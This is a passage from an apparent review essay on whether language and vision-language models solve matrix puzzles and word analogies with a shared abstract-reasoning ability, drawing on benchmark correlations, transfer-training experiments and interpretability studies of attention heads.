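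A correlation between matrices and word analogies would be informative only if it exceeded what the general factor predicts. If both tests had loadings of .8, the factor alone would imply a correlation of .64. The correlation that remains after accounting for the factor is (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), where *r* is the observed correlation and *a* and *b* are the loadings. With an observed correlation of .75, this gives (.75 − .64) / .36, or about .31, which would be some evidence of a link specific to the two tests. None of the ten benchmarks is a matrix or word analogy test, so the remaining correlation can't be calculated from the analysis of the 156 models.

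The researchers also compared their own tests with outside benchmarks, using up to ten models. Their tests included the RAVEN pictures, the game of searching boxes for tokens, and a card-sorting test in which the solver must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Models' average scores across all these tests correlated .86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. The researchers then paired individual tests with benchmarks they thought required the same ability.

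| Test | Outside benchmark | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box search, text, hard version | Questions about passages that arrive one word at a time | .43 | 10 |
| Card sorting, text, hard version | Switching between tasks within a conversation | .24 | 10 |
| RAVEN pictures | ARC-AGI-2 | .87 | 6 |

Neither of the first two correlations is distinguishable from zero with so few models. Scores on the RAVEN pictures correlated .87 with ARC-AGI-2 but only .09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign of a separate factor for abstract visual reasoning.

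The .87 correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and the other five scored between 5% and 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores give a correlation of about .65, and with only five models, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance roughly one time in four. The .09 may reflect how well the models see more than how well they reason, since the ten models scored only 10% to 49% on the pictures. If the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 is real, though, sight probably doesn't explain it, because models usually receive ARC grids as digits. The correlation would then be between two tests of finding rules in grids. The study did not include word analogies, so it doesn't show whether skill at them is related to skill at matrices.

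### Training on one format and testing on another

A researcher who trains a model on one kind of puzzle knows what changed. If that training raises scores on another kind, the two have something in common, though it may be only vocabulary or layout.

Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, adapted the PGM team's analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows two example rows of figures that follow a relation, such as OR, and an unfinished row to complete from four options. In simple puzzles, the relation governs the same attribute in the examples and the unfinished row. In hard puzzles, the attribute changes, and the simple training puzzles never pair those attributes with those relations. The researchers produced every puzzle as both an image and a text description, and trained a vision-language model with 8 billion weights.

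When trained only on simple puzzles, whether as text, images or a mixture, the model never scored above 25% on hard ones in either format, which is what guessing among four options would give. The researchers then added hard puzzles to the training, but only as text. The model soon solved at least 95% of hard text puzzles, and its score on hard image puzzles, which it had never trained on, rose to 35%. Adding a short preliminary phase, in which the model practised writing out simple images as text before solving them, raised the image score to 56%.

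Skill with a rule carried over only partly from text to pictures, since the 56% is well above guessing but about 40 points below the text score. The same training worked better on two other tasks, with scores of 96% on finding a path through a grid and 76% on reading numbers along a path in a table. Mixing all three tasks in training raised scores on those two but lowered them on the analogies. The transfer to images failed when the researchers removed the intermediate written reasoning from the training examples.

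After the preliminary phase, the model could answer directly from the image at test time about as well as a model that always converted the image to text first. What it had learned from the conversion carried over to how it processed images.

Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, tested how much of a language model has to change before it can solve matrix puzzles. They used Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion weights, and RAVEN puzzles written as sentences such as "a large lime square rotated at 180 degrees". Without further training, the model got 12.9% right, where guessing gives 12.5%. When they adjusted only the input layer, which turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, the score rose to nearly 100%.

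The near-perfect score that Yun and her coworkers reported may not reflect the use of any rule, because they used RAVEN's original answer sets, which they knew were flawed, to match an earlier study. The score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the ability to solve matrices was already present and needed only suitable input.

In one transfer experiment, researchers adjusted a model's input layer on puzzles with one central figure, then continued training on two other layouts. With this head start, 80 examples of a new layout worked about as well as 8,000 without it. But a head start on the same puzzles with randomly shuffled answers, which left no rule to learn, helped almost as much. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting used to words like "lime" and "rotated" rather than from transfer of reasoning.

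Knowledge can also fail to carry over when an image network and a language model are combined. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, joined an image network that could recognise things such as pizzas and umbrellas to a language model that had learned the words for them. When they left a thing out of the paired images and captions used to join the two, the combined model detected it in 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full set.

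These experiments test transfer between text and pictures, or between layouts. None of them trains a model on matrices and tests it on word analogies, which would directly test whether the skills carry over. That experiment would need a control like the shuffled answers, because any extra training might make a model better at choosing among options. It would also need word analogies built from facts the model already knows, so that wrong answers could be attributed to reasoning rather than missing knowledge. It would probably find little transfer, since Czinczoll and colleagues found that even training on some kinds of word analogy made models worse at others.

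### Inside a model solving a word analogy

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied how three language models complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They removed questions where a model couldn't name the author of each book when asked directly, because a wrong answer might only show missing knowledge. They also removed questions where the model gave "George Orwell" without seeing "Jane Austen", because it wasn't using the first pair. From the rest, they took 500 analogies that each model got right and 500 that it got wrong.

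Language models process text in layers, each of which revises the list of numbers attached to every word. Lee and colleagues blocked the final position's access to one earlier word at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Blocking access to *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking access to "Jane Austen" or *1984* hurt the model's answers, mainly in the middle and upper layers, so by that stage the numbers at "Jane Austen" held most of what the model needed from the first pair.

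The researchers copied those numbers into a second prompt that led the model to put their contents into words. Facts about the individual names and titles appeared whether or not the model had answered correctly. The relation, "author of", appeared much less often when the model had answered wrongly. The model can therefore know both facts but fail to link them and miss the analogy.

The model also failed some analogies even though it seemed to have formed the relation. When the researchers replaced the first pair in a failed analogy with a pair that had worked elsewhere, such as another author and book, 32% to 38% of the failures became correct. They then copied the model's internal numbers for the second word ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which connects the two halves, and this fixed 26% to 38% of the remaining failures. In those cases, the relation had apparently not reached the place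 where the model applies it. People, by contrast, usually have trouble finding the relation and can complete the analogy fairly easily once someone gives it to them.

Models seem to have a similar difficulty with picture analogies. Du, Zou and colleagues (2026) note in *CARV* that two earlier benchmarks of picture analogies both found models worse at applying a change to a new image than at identifying it. This shared difficulty is weak evidence that models use the same mechanisms for word and picture analogies, because the studies used different models and any solver has to apply the relation it finds.

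### Objects and relations in pictures

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language models as they compare images, using a task borrowed from research on children. The model sees two sample images with a made-up name, such as XXX, and has to say which of two new images is also an XXX. For example, each sample might show three figures in the order small, large, small. One option has the same order of sizes but new shapes and colours, and the other reuses figures from the samples in a different order. Neither is strictly correct. Young children tend to pick the option with the familiar figures, while adults tend to pick the one with the same size relation.

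GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the relation when they answered directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 32%. When told to think step by step, those two chose it 100% and 83% of the time. Larger models within a family also generally chose the relation more often.

The researchers then compared the numbers that each layer of the open models produced for the four images. In the versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, the early layers' numbers for the samples resembled those for the image with the same objects. From the middle layers onwards, they resembled those for the image with the same relation. This switch came earlier in the larger model. In the smallest version, with 0.8 billion weights, the switch did not happen, and the model chose at random.

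A few attention heads, components that move information from one part of the input to another, had most of the influence on the choice. When the researchers switched off the three heads in Gemma-4-26B that most favoured the relation, its direct answers fell to chance. With those heads still off, the model chose the relation every time when they let it reason in words. So the model could reach the answer either through those heads or through written reasoning.

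That result is mixed evidence for a shared ability. Written reasoning let the model solve a picture problem the same way it would solve a word analogy. But the model also had a second, separate way to reach the same answer, which does not fit the idea that every relational task depends on a single ability.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that switching off the three relational heads lowered accuracy on ARC tasks more than switching off three random heads, in both versions of Gemma they tried. This is the most direct evidence so far that one component contributes to two different tests of finding relations. But random heads are a weak comparison, because most heads have almost no effect on the original task, and heads that matter a lot for one task may matter for nearly everything. A stricter control would be to switch off equally influential heads with no preference for relations. Word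 analogies would be a natural next test.

### Word relations in image models

Gideoni and colleagues tested the reverse connection, whether image models contain the relations behind word analogies. They started from Mikolov's questions and collected 5 to 10 photographs for each of 746 concepts, which gave 15,455 analogies. An image model turned each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers, and the average of the vectors for photographs of kings served as its vector for "king". They then applied word2vec's arithmetic, king − man + woman, and counted the answer as correct if "queen" was among the ten concepts nearest the result.

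Every text model succeeded on more than 75% of the analogies and every image model on fewer than 45%. Allowing ten candidates makes the test easier, and Linzen's objection also applies here, since a model can succeed by returning near neighbours without the arithmetic. The image models still had some of the structure. On average they ranked the right answer lower than 100th out of 746, whereas random ordering would put it around 373rd.

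The researchers conclude that where an analogy holds in text but fails in images, no linear map can turn each text vector into the matching image vector. Linear maps, which often join image networks to language models, preserve sums and differences. If king − queen = man − woman holds in text, then *T*(king) − *T*(queen) = *T*(man) − *T*(woman) for any linear map *T*. If *T* turned each text vector into the matching image vector, the analogy would therefore hold in images too.

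The proof holds for exact equalities, but real vectors satisfy them only roughly, so a map could still be a good approximation. Gideoni and colleagues go further and argue that the mismatch comes from the data, because photographs and captions contain different information, and that larger models won't remove it. Some of the mismatch surely does come from the data, since a photograph of Paris does not show that it is the capital of France, and many of Mikolov's questions are about countries and cities.

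In a last experiment relevant to matrix puzzles, the researchers built 37 vision-language models that differed only in their image network, and tested how closely each network's measure of similarity matched the language model's. Models with a closer match tended to score higher on four benchmarks of simple visual failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On Bongard problems, which ask what distinguishes two sets of shapes, the correlation was close to zero, perhaps because the models couldn't do that kind of reasoning in any format.

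### Three positions

After these results, there are still three defensible views of what success on matrices and word analogies means. The table gives each view and a result that would count against it.

| Position | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, which poor perception can hide | A model that reads both formats well should do about equally well on both tests | A model that knows the words and describes the matrices correctly, yet can find the rule in only one test |
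| Different skills and knowledge | A model can gain one skill without the other | Training on matrices that improves word analogies more than training on shuffled answers does |
| No verdict without robustness | A score shows abstract reasoning only if it survives changes that don't trouble people | Ordinary scores that reliably predict scores on altered puzzles |

The last view is compatible with either of the others because it concerns the quality of the evidence, not the number of abilities.

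#### One ability, which poor perception can hide

The best evidence comes from puzzles that stay the same while the format changes, such as the ConceptARC tasks that o3 mostly solved as digits and mostly missed as images. Park and colleagues transferred a model's skill at hard analogies from text to images by teaching it to describe images in words. Yun and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 could work out which objects switch on a light. It got 26% right from written descriptions and 95% when they trained a new image network to supply its input, leaving Llama 2 itself unchanged. With images, it did much better on average when given a separate picture of each object than when given the whole scene.

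By contrast, Du and colleagues built picture analogies whose images should be easy to make out. The images show one or two everyday items on, under or beside a table or chair, and the solver has to combine the changes in two pairs of images. If a wooden table turns red in one pair and one bottle becomes two in the other, the solver may have to apply both changes to a new image. In other puzzles, the solver applies only the changes that the pairs share, or only those found in one of them.

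GPT-5.1 solved 81% of the puzzles with a single pair. On puzzles that required applying all the changes from two pairs with different starting images, it solved 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40%. Three people solved every two-pair puzzle. The stronger models mostly failed at splitting the changes into separate rules, while the weaker ones more often misdescribed the images. An AI model made these diagnoses and agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample, so the proportions are approximate. The diagnoses are still consistent with results on realistic puzzles, where the best models missed about one in ten after describing the picture correctly.

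Defenders of the perception explanation can answer that splitting a change into parts is itself a kind of perception, as it was for the children who did better on matrices with one feature at a time. But if every failure can count as a failure of perception, no result could show that the reasoning was missing. The explanation needs a measure of perception that doesn't depend on whether the solver got the puzzle right. Even with such a measure, digits and pictures are two forms of one puzzle, so closing the performance gap between them would not show that the same ability solves word analogies.

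#### Different skills and knowledge

The first reason to think the two skills are separate is that word analogies require factual knowledge and matrix puzzles don't. Lee and colleagues had to test each model's knowledge before they could study its reasoning. The image models in Gideoni and colleagues' study were trained on many photographs but still lacked many of the relations that text models learn.

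Programs built for one test, such as ARLC and RelBERT, also show that a system can have one skill without the other. General models can be uneven too. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did far better on matrices than on sequence puzzles, which are very similar. If skill doesn't carry over reliably between two such similar visual puzzles, there is little reason to expect it to carry over between visual puzzles and word analogies.

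Visual puzzles and word analogies may require different knowledge but the same reasoning. A mind with the single matching process that Gentner proposed would still fail an analogy about a country it had never heard of. Specialised programs show that the two skills can be built separately, but a general model might still use the same mechanisms for both, as the relational heads in Gemma suggest on a small scale.

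A single puzzle can also draw on both knowledge and rule-finding. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, made 200 grid tasks in the style of ARC whose rules come from the real world. In one, some cells stand for ice, which melts only where it touches cells that stand for hot water. The ice and hot water then become cold water, and the number of cells stays the same. A solver has to find the rule in the grid, and knowing about ice makes that much easier. *ARCANA* reports that undergraduates solved the tasks reliably and that language models lagged behind them. Such puzzles combine features of both tests, so a model could fail them because it lacks either the knowledge or the ability to find rules.

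The dispute may be about how much a shared process contributes to performance on the two tests. If the contribution is large, skill on one test should help a great deal on the other. If it is small, the scores could be nearly independent even though the process exists, and the two sides would disagree about very little.

#### No verdict without robustness

The training studies give new support to the critics who altered the letter strings and the Digit Matrices. In Yun and colleagues' study, training on shuffled answers helped nearly as much as training on real ones, which an ordinary transfer score would not have shown. Some word analogy questions had to be discarded because models answered them without the first pair, so a correct answer may not involve analogy.

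Models were also fragile in the image studies. Minegishi and colleagues slightly varied the shade and size of each figure, keeping red figures red and small figures small. With the largest variations, the share of relational choices fell from about 75% to 50% in a small version of Gemma, and from about 100% to 92% in a larger one. The larger model's smaller drop suggests that this weakness shrinks as models improve.

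Yun and colleagues give the most careful response to the demand for robustness. They argue that a database can be abstract inside even if it accepts queries in only one language. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of minds with thermostats. A thermostat's mechanism is so simple that it could just as well control the water in a tank, whereas a richer system is tied more closely to its surroundings and has to adapt when they change. On this view, failing an unfamiliar format without practice is weak evidence that a system can't reason abstractly.

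That defense applies to a model that fails at first and then adapts quickly, but not to one whose improvement comes from learning surface features. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the input may only match a puzzle to abilities the model already had.

Critics also have to say in advance which alterations count. GPT-5.4 has mastered the shuffled alphabet that GPT-3 failed on, and if critics answer each success with a new alteration, no result can prove them wrong. A fair test would give the same altered puzzles to people, who often make mistakes on them too. A model that passed would have shown a dependable skill at that kind of puzzle. It could still be dependable on every version of a matrix and unreliable on word analogies, so testing robustness within one kind of puzzle can't replace testing transfer between the two.
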